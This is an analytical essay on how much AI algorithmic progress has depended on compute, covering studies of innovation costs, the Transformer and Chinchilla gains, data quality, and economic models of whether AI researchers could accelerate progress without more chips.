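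Some chips break. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory caused nearly half of them. Many of those chips could be used again after a restart or repair, so obsolescence is usually the bigger problem. Suppose a new chip does three times as many calculations with the same electricity. An old chip is still worth running if customers pay more than the cost of its power. But if the building can't get any more electricity, the old chip uses power that would let a new one do three times as many calculations, so the owner may throw the old chip away even though it still works.

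Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, with $6 billion spent on chips and other equipment that last five years, and $4 billion on a building and power supply that last 25. Spread evenly over those lifetimes, the cost is $1.36 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would be $2.16 billion. If the equipment lasted 40 years, as much railway construction did, the annual cost would be $310 million.

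Slow adoption would weaken the argument that companies should build now because AI will eventually spread everywhere. If AI takes 40 years to have its full effect, as electricity did, data centre owners will have to replace their chips about eight times. A chip that sits idle in 2027 will not help a factory that starts using AI in 2040. The buildings, power lines and grid connections could still be useful then, so a government that expects slow adoption has a better case for subsidising those than for subsidising chips.

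An AI company that replaces its chips every five years can switch sooner to hardware that suits a new algorithm than it could if the chips lasted longer. Factory owners put off electrification partly because their old buildings were too good to throw away, and a railway company that had chosen the wrong gauge was stuck with it for decades.

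## How far past algorithmic advances depended on compute

Finding a better AI algorithm can take much less compute than getting the full benefit from it. People who say that progress "depends on compute" often don't say whether they mean the finding or the using. Electric motors may be a useful comparison. An engineer in the 1890s could test one on a single machine, but a factory owner often had to rebuild the factory to get the full benefit.

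If finding new methods takes huge amounts of compute, adding chips to data centres should lead to more discoveries, and small groups have little chance of making them. If new methods take little compute to find but are useful mainly in large training runs, a university team could invent the next one, though the companies with the most chips would gain most from it.

### The cost of finding 36 innovations

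*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how much compute algorithmic discoveries required. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours international limits on AI development, and he wanted to know whether restricting compute would slow research. He listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, all in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Both companies had published unusually full accounts of their methods.

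For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations needed to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

All the experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 80,000 times as many. One H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3.1, is about 12 times as fast as the whole 2017 machine. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could repeat the Transformer experiments in about three and a half hours, for less than $60 at $2 per chip-hour.

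Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. Either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. He concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These caps are less strict than they sound, because the H100 dates from 2022 and a lab in 2017 would have needed about 750 P100s to match eight of them. The two caps also rule out different innovations. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and can be checked with a short test. But some of those tests needed a lot of hardware, and one, for a method of splitting a model across many chips, used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Barnett's table puts 21 innovations at or below GPT-2's compute,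 but seven of them used more hardware than eight H100s, so a lab under both caps could have developed only about 14 of the 36.

The computation used per innovation has also grown, by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) among innovations that took a meaningful amount. The computation a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method, took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 2024, almost 4,000 times as many as the Transformer. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s.

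Researchers may have used more compute partly because they had it. Barnett found that teams with more hardware tended to use more operations, and some of them could probably have managed with fewer. The compute used in the largest training runs also grew four to five times a year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which is faster than the compute used to develop innovations grew. So innovations have been taking more compute in absolute terms but less relative to the models that use them. Latent attention, for example, took about 5% as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's final run.

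### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's totals cover only published experiments. Teams also try many ideas that fail, and the leading labs now spend a large part of their R&D compute on experiments. The omission hardly matters for the Transformer, because even if Google's unpublished experiments took 100 times as much compute as the published ones, the total would be roughly a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's final run. It could matter a lot for latent attention, where unpublished experiments that took 20 times as much compute as the published ones would have used about as much as that whole run.

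The totals also leave out earlier research. The Transformer built on attention, a mechanism for weighing one part of the input against another that other researchers had introduced in 2014.

A more serious omission is the compute needed to show that an idea works at full size. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was plentiful, so the benefit wasn't obvious. It became important once models were much larger.

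Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes open models, screened for this problem by accepting a change to its pretraining recipe only if it improved compute efficiency at every size in a series of progressively larger models. A small team can have an idea and run the first test, but may lack the compute to test it at the larger sizes.

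Barnett's catalogue also misses anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. Those labs have the most compute, and their private discoveries may have required far more of it. The catalogue doesn't cover reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which have produced much of the recent progress. The selection is a little skewed even for the two companies it covers, since developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

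There is quite strong evidence that discovering the Transformer and other early methods took little compute, but much weaker evidence that this is true of methods discovered since about 2022.

### A 22,000-fold improvement

Measuring how much compute an innovation needs in order to pay off is harder, because researchers first have to know how large the total improvement has been. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted variations on this formula:

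L = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The other letters, except the constant e, are estimated from the data. The formula treats each year of better algorithms as equivalent to enlarging the model and its training data, each by a fixed percentage. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

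Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic advances halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over about a decade, that adds up to a 22,000-fold reduction. Even so, they found that growth in physical compute had contributed more to better performance than algorithms had.

The formula assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms in any given year. But the labs with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued that allowing for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his newsletter for Epoch AI.

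Later estimates have been higher but no more precise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to 50-fold. The estimate depended heavily on which family of Llama models they used to work out how much capability rises with compute.

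Ho's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency had improved tenfold a year, though he noted that this looks odd. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs aren't very different.

### LSTMs and Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, putting an older version of one component back into a modern model and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

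Experiments on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters showed mostly small gains. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding each token's position in the text reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The largest gain from a design change, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the model's internal values within a reasonable range. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

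Even these figures overstated the gains. The separate gains multiplied together suggested that a modern Transformer would be about 3.5 times as efficient as one built in the 2017 style, but the measured figure was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car runs worse than a real Model T did because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

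Their own ablations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to less than 100-fold, which left a gain of at least 200-fold unexplained.

Most of the rest seems to come from the change from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

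L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on this text, and C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14% of the LSTM's loss above 1.9, but about 19% of either Transformer's. As compute increases, the two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate and the LSTM falls further behind.

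The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the same loss at about 10¹⁵ operations, and 29 times as much at around 10¹⁷. Extending the curves to the larger runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At the typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, even the older kind of Transformer has an estimated gain of 352 over the LSTM. On that estimate, a Transformer would need 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to match an LSTM trained with the whole 2023 budget, slightly less than Google used for all the experiments in its 2017 paper.

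### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large gain came from changing how developers divided their compute between model size and data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained many models with different mixtures of parameters and data and found that the two should grow at about the same rate. They built a model called Chinchilla to test this, and people now use that name for the rule, which is often summarised as 20 tokens per parameter.

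For a training run of 10²³ operations, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives 29 billion parameters and almost 580 billion tokens. The smaller model should have a lower loss for the same training compute, and it is also much cheaper to run.

This saves more at larger compute budgets. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. Ho and colleagues calculated a similar gain of two to four for the largest language models of their time.

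By Barnett's estimate, the Chinchilla experiments behind this discovery took 1.05 × 10²³ operations, about 2,600 times as many as the Transformer experiments and a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected the Kaplan rule sooner because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs. Byrnes admits he has no experience of training language models, but both reasons are consistent with these figures.

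The Chinchilla rule shows that some important methods take a lot of compute to find. A small lab in 2020 could have run the comparison at 10²⁰ operations and seen no difference worth reporting.

### How to divide a gain of 3,360

At the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, the product of 352 for the first Transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for innovations whose gains don't seem to depend on scale. This total is from the current version of the study. Commentators often quote larger totals from the first version, such as 6,930 for the same period or more than 20,000 by 2025.

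The two scale-dependent changes together improved efficiency about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7). Because the gains multiply, dividing 1,300 by the total gain of 3,360 doesn't give their share of the improvement. That division would credit them with 39% and leave 61% for the remaining innovations, which improved efficiency only 2.6-fold. Similarly, when two tenfold improvements combine into a hundredfold gain, each accounts for half the improvement, but division would credit each with only 10%.

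Logarithms solve the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 100 is 2, so each tenfold improvement gets half the credit. The same method gives these shares for language models:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
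| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total gain at one particular compute budget. With less compute, both the total gain and their share of it would be smaller.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. If a company kept building larger mixture-of-experts models, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would show a constant twofold gain, with no yearly improvement, compared with an ordinary Transformer. Much of the progress implied by the eight-month halving time may therefore come from larger budgets rather than new inventions.

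### How far the curves can stretch

The comparison with LSTMs has a large weakness, which is that the biggest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the estimate for 2023 applies to a budget of about 10²². Ho wrote in a newsletter for Epoch AI that the study "involves heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude." The final experiments took three days on eight older chips, so a well-equipped company could fairly easily check the result at a much larger scale.

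Over such a distance, a small error in the slopes produces a very large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The upper end would more than explain the 22,000-fold improvement, while the lower end would explain hardly any of the gap. In both cases, the change to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain they measured.

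The LSTM curve could also understate how well large LSTMs can perform, because researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. Earlier evidence on whether a new design changes the slope is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several designs in translation.

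The Transformer's advantage very likely grew with scale, since it more than tripled within the range of the experiments. The figure of 352 is much less certain, and so is the 88% share that depends on it.

### Better data

Another explanation for the 22,000-fold gain is that most of it came from better training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has made the best-known case for this, and Ho sets out the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI. Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data written by people, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

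Labs' high spending on data shows that they think it is valuable, but not how much compute it saves. Ho finds the strongest evidence in synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

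In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of newer data and newer training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

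The split is approximate because the gains overlap. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement, but models with both the new recipe and the new data improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

This result can be reconciled with the finding that the Transformer accounted for most of the gains, because the two studies cover different things. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and found the best balance of parameters and data for every combination they trained. Their comparison therefore leaves out both of the changes that mattered most in the MIT study. The MIT team also measured success differently, by how well models predict ordinary web text. Training a model on carefully chosen educational pages may do little for that, even if the model gets much better at answering exam questions.

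The Transformer, then, may well explain most of the progress in predicting text since 2012, and better data may well explain most of the progress on tests since 2019. Byrnes's rough analysis in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* fits this. In 2026 a small model called nanochat, trained for $73, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for software that makes better use of the chips. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that the explanation is plausible.

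Patel and Han suspect that better data helps small models more than large ones. A small model has limited capacity for what it learns, while a very large one can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. They also think their experiment underestimates the value of new model designs, many of which are meant to keep large training runs from breaking down. A method that keeps a run on 100,000 chips stable would show almost no gain in a model trained on eight.

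If data explains most of the recent gains, the link between compute and progress since 2019 is weaker than the MIT figures suggest. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, a pattern that better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Compute may still have helped indirectly, since labs often use large models to generate synthetic data for training smaller ones.

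### Mixture of experts

Forethought thinks the MIT study probably understates the importance of scale. The study used an earlier estimate that mixture-of-experts models are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size. This was the largest gain it treated as constant across sizes.

Two other papers found much larger gains that kept rising with compute. One found a 7-fold gain for a run of 10²² operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain for a run of only 10²⁰. Replacing 2 with 7 in the calculation for 2023 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, more than half of the 22,000 it is meant to explain. Using 20 would raise the total to almost 34,000, well above the 22,000.

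These papers make it more likely that algorithmic gains depend on scale. But the total deserves little trust, even though it happens to be close to 22,000, because two estimates of the same gain differ this much and the smaller run has the larger figure.

### Were the key ideas cheap to find?

Josephson argues that the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago added three improvements that work at any model size to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and found a combined gain of about 3.5 times. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times for large models. Josephson mainly wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips, and he thought the need for large experiments made this harder.

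He is probably right about where the largest gains came from, but the Transformer doesn't support his claim about how much compute it took to find them. Its inventors used eight chips. Its advantage over the LSTM was already almost eightfold at 10¹⁵ operations, 40,000 times fewer than they used, so a team with far less compute could have noticed it. But nobody could have measured at that size how much the advantage would grow.

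Some of the benefit also came without more compute. Using the larger totals from the first version of the MIT study, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with a 155-fold gain for someone who used 10¹⁸ operations throughout. On a logarithmic scale, the person with fixed compute still got about half of the progress, almost all of it from the Transformer. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think the gain over a decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected under Moore's law.

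Companies that build the largest models therefore gained much more from the same published ideas. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from benchmark scores. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, greater scale alone could explain all of the improvement in the best models' scores on a broad test of knowledge. Better algorithms mattered most in helping much smaller models reach scores that once required large models.

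The Transformer thus took little compute to find but needed scale to deliver its full benefit. Other advances fit this pattern less well or not at all. The Chinchilla rule took a lot of compute to find and had almost no value in small runs. Several recent innovations in DeepSeek-V3 took more than 10²³ operations to find, though that was still a small fraction of the compute in the final model. Better data seems to help small models at least as much as large ones.

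The general pattern rests on little more than one case, the Transformer. If the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain, the compute needed to find it is a poor guide to how much will be needed to find its successor. The successor could be found using eight chips, or its advantage might not show until somebody tries it on 10,000.

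## Whether research effort can replace compute

If finding the Transformer's successor takes 10,000 chips, a lab with fewer chips might still find it by using more or better researchers. Economists ask how far research effort can replace chips. For example, how much faster would a lab's algorithms improve if it had ten times as much research effort, from people or AI systems, but no more chips for experiments?

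Whether research effort can replace compute matters most if AI systems take over AI research. If it can, those systems could speed up their own development in existing data centres. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion when the acceleration sustains itself without additional hardware. Otherwise, progress will depend on the supply of chips, however many AI systems a lab can run as researchers.

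### A formula for research

Economists often describe production with a formula that combines two inputs. For AI research it is

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is compute for research, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can keep increasing research by adding either one. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits research. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

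Suppose the inputs have equal weight and K, L and F all start at 1. If L then rises to 10, F rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3, with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8.

| Elasticity | Research with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

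With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research works like a project that takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments. Researchers who think ten times as fast finish in 55 days, which makes them 1.8 times as productive. If they thought infinitely fast, they would still have to wait 50 days for the experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect this formula to the speed of algorithmic progress:

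dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, multiplying research by 4.3 makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and multiplying it by 1.8 makes progress 1.5 times as fast.

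Once AI systems can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, so L grows along with A. If σ is above 1, an explosion then requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. They find this fairly implausible, because a human team of fixed size would then already be producing faster and faster growth.

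### What four labs bought

Nobody can observe σ directly, but a company's purchases give some indication of it. If labs keep their costs down, then

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, which didn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from company accounts where they could and estimated the rest from sources such as job advertisements. They used the cost of renting chips as the price of compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute,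 a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs had bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of total spending on the two. If compute and labour were complements, cheaper compute should have raised the wage share. With an elasticity of 2.58 and equal weights on the two inputs, ten times the research labour would raise output 4.6-fold if compute stayed fixed.

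### When the experiments have to grow

The baseline treats an operation in 2024 as having the same research value as an operation in 2014. But a lab that trains much larger models may need much larger experiments to find out what works on them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, replacing K in the formula with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models:

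E = x × K/T

T is the compute used for training, and x measures how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000.

This change lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

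The result reverses because the baseline uses the price of an operation, while the second version uses the price of a full-sized experiment. If the price of an operation halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, a full-sized experiment costs twice as much. In the baseline, labs are buying a lot of compute after it has become cheaper, which suggests they are using it in place of people. In the second version, they keep paying for experiments that have become more expensive, which suggests they can't do without them.

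The second version is a more plausible description of research, since some methods look good in small models and fail in large ones. Its data are worse, though, because research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, so the number of full-sized experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong." *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both.

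Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the baseline were right, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. The change is weaker evidence against the baseline than it seems, because they calculated research compute by dividing training compute by three, so nearly the same number appears on both sides of their equation.

The baseline estimate is also uncertain. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the elasticity to 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true figure could easily be below 1. The second version gave results close to or below zero in every test. Data from four companies and a guessed ratio are not enough to choose between the two versions, but the estimates show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the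 models.

### Experimental, inference and training compute

Two models from autumn 2026 distinguish more finely between the kinds of compute used in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, separates the experimental compute used to test ideas, the inference compute used to run AI researchers, and the training compute used to turn a better algorithm into a better model. A lab could have plenty of one kind and too little of another.

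Training compute could hold a lab back even if its AI researchers had no trouble finding new methods, because some improvements depend on scale. The paper illustrates this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, and A and T mean the same as before. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more training compute. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation for the past pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different methods.

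The paper then estimates how much each new model would have to help with research for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The threshold is

1 ÷ (return to research × effect of algorithms on capability) = 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points, which is a gain of about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. On these numbers, there was no self-sustaining acceleration, although the effect per point seemed to be increasing.

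The gap between the reported 9% and the 15% threshold offers limited reassurance, because the threshold depends on the assumed return to research. This return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, and the paper assumes that efficiency and inputs both triple every year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho has guessed, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed.

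*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) focuses on inference compute. Its model divides AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. In the model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited inference compute. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. But if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work.

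Tadepalli calculated how many times capability and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. Both numbers must exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and the 95% range for efficiency was 0.45 to 2.52. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion and puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

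Tadepalli says that the model leaves out experimental and training compute. A shortage of either would make an explosion less likely. The model also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than any person, and such systems could make an explosion more likely.

Tadepalli's 1.07 is also the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff alone, but labs were buying far more chips for experiments too, and some of the improvement must have come from those. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, shows how much this could matter. If the elasticity is 1, compute has a weight of two-thirds and chips are fixed, extra labour counts for only a third as much as it would if labour were the only input. That cuts the estimated return to research to a third of its value, which is below 1. A similar correction would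 take Tadepalli's efficiency estimate well below 1, so labour and compute may need to be better than average substitutes for an explosion to happen.

### Davidson and Erdil on the bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Daniel Eth nevertheless conclude in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that there are plausible ways around it. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them with better judgement, and find efficiency gains that let the same chips do more.

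In Whitfill and Wu's second formula, x is higher when researchers learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, which in effect assumes that AI researchers will be no better than people at predicting how a small result will scale. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and ten times the research effort also triples x. Output then rises 4.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold if x stays the same. Even with an elasticity of zero, output would triple. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much x could rise with better researchers, which nobody has measured.

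Efficiency gains are a less certain way to overcome a shortage of research compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But the lab can also use the method to improve its best model, and it may then need to experiment on better models too. Whitfill and Wu note that such a gain leaves the ratio of research compute to training compute unchanged. The gain helps only if researchers can keep learning from models that fall further behind the best one.

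AI systems could also make a lot of progress on the software that runs models, which takes little compute to test. But if the existing software already gets 50% of a chip's top speed, improvements can at most double the speed. New model designs may offer larger gains, but they take more compute to test. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), Davidson and James Tillman discussed how automated researchers with little compute for experiments would be affected if some methods work only at large scale.

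Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to help run Epoch AI, is more doubtful. He has argued that AI research needs experiments at scale and that more thinking can't replace them. Erdil also worked on GATE, an Epoch AI model of automation and the source of Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61. If that figure also applied to research labour and experimental compute, with equal weights, ten times the labour would raise output 2.1-fold, and no increase in labour alone could raise it more than about threefold.

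Erdil thinks a software explosion is possible. In the November 2026 debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he described it as a feedback loop that might produce ten years of progress in six months from a fixed pool of compute. He put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20%, and said the evidence didn't justify a much higher estimate. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%.

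Recent progress inside the labs doesn't settle whether research effort can replace compute, because leading labs have also been adding chips. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed in a year. Patel takes this as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

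Davidson's workarounds are reasonable, and they make it hard to defend a strict limit on research speed, such as twice the current pace. But they don't show that research could speed up tenfold or more on the same chips. That would require AI researchers to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, and Erdil's doubts seem justified until someone tests whether they can.

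### An experiment that could settle it

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that a lab give its teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill also suggest randomising compute budgets. Such experiments would be expensive with human researchers, so a lab could use AI agents for the extra labour.

The differences between teams would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling research labour raises output by 46% if the elasticity is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in a small trial. A hundredfold increase would raise output 30-fold at the higher elasticity and not quite twofold at the lower. The paper's cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. That would be useful, but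 few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish 46% from 33%.

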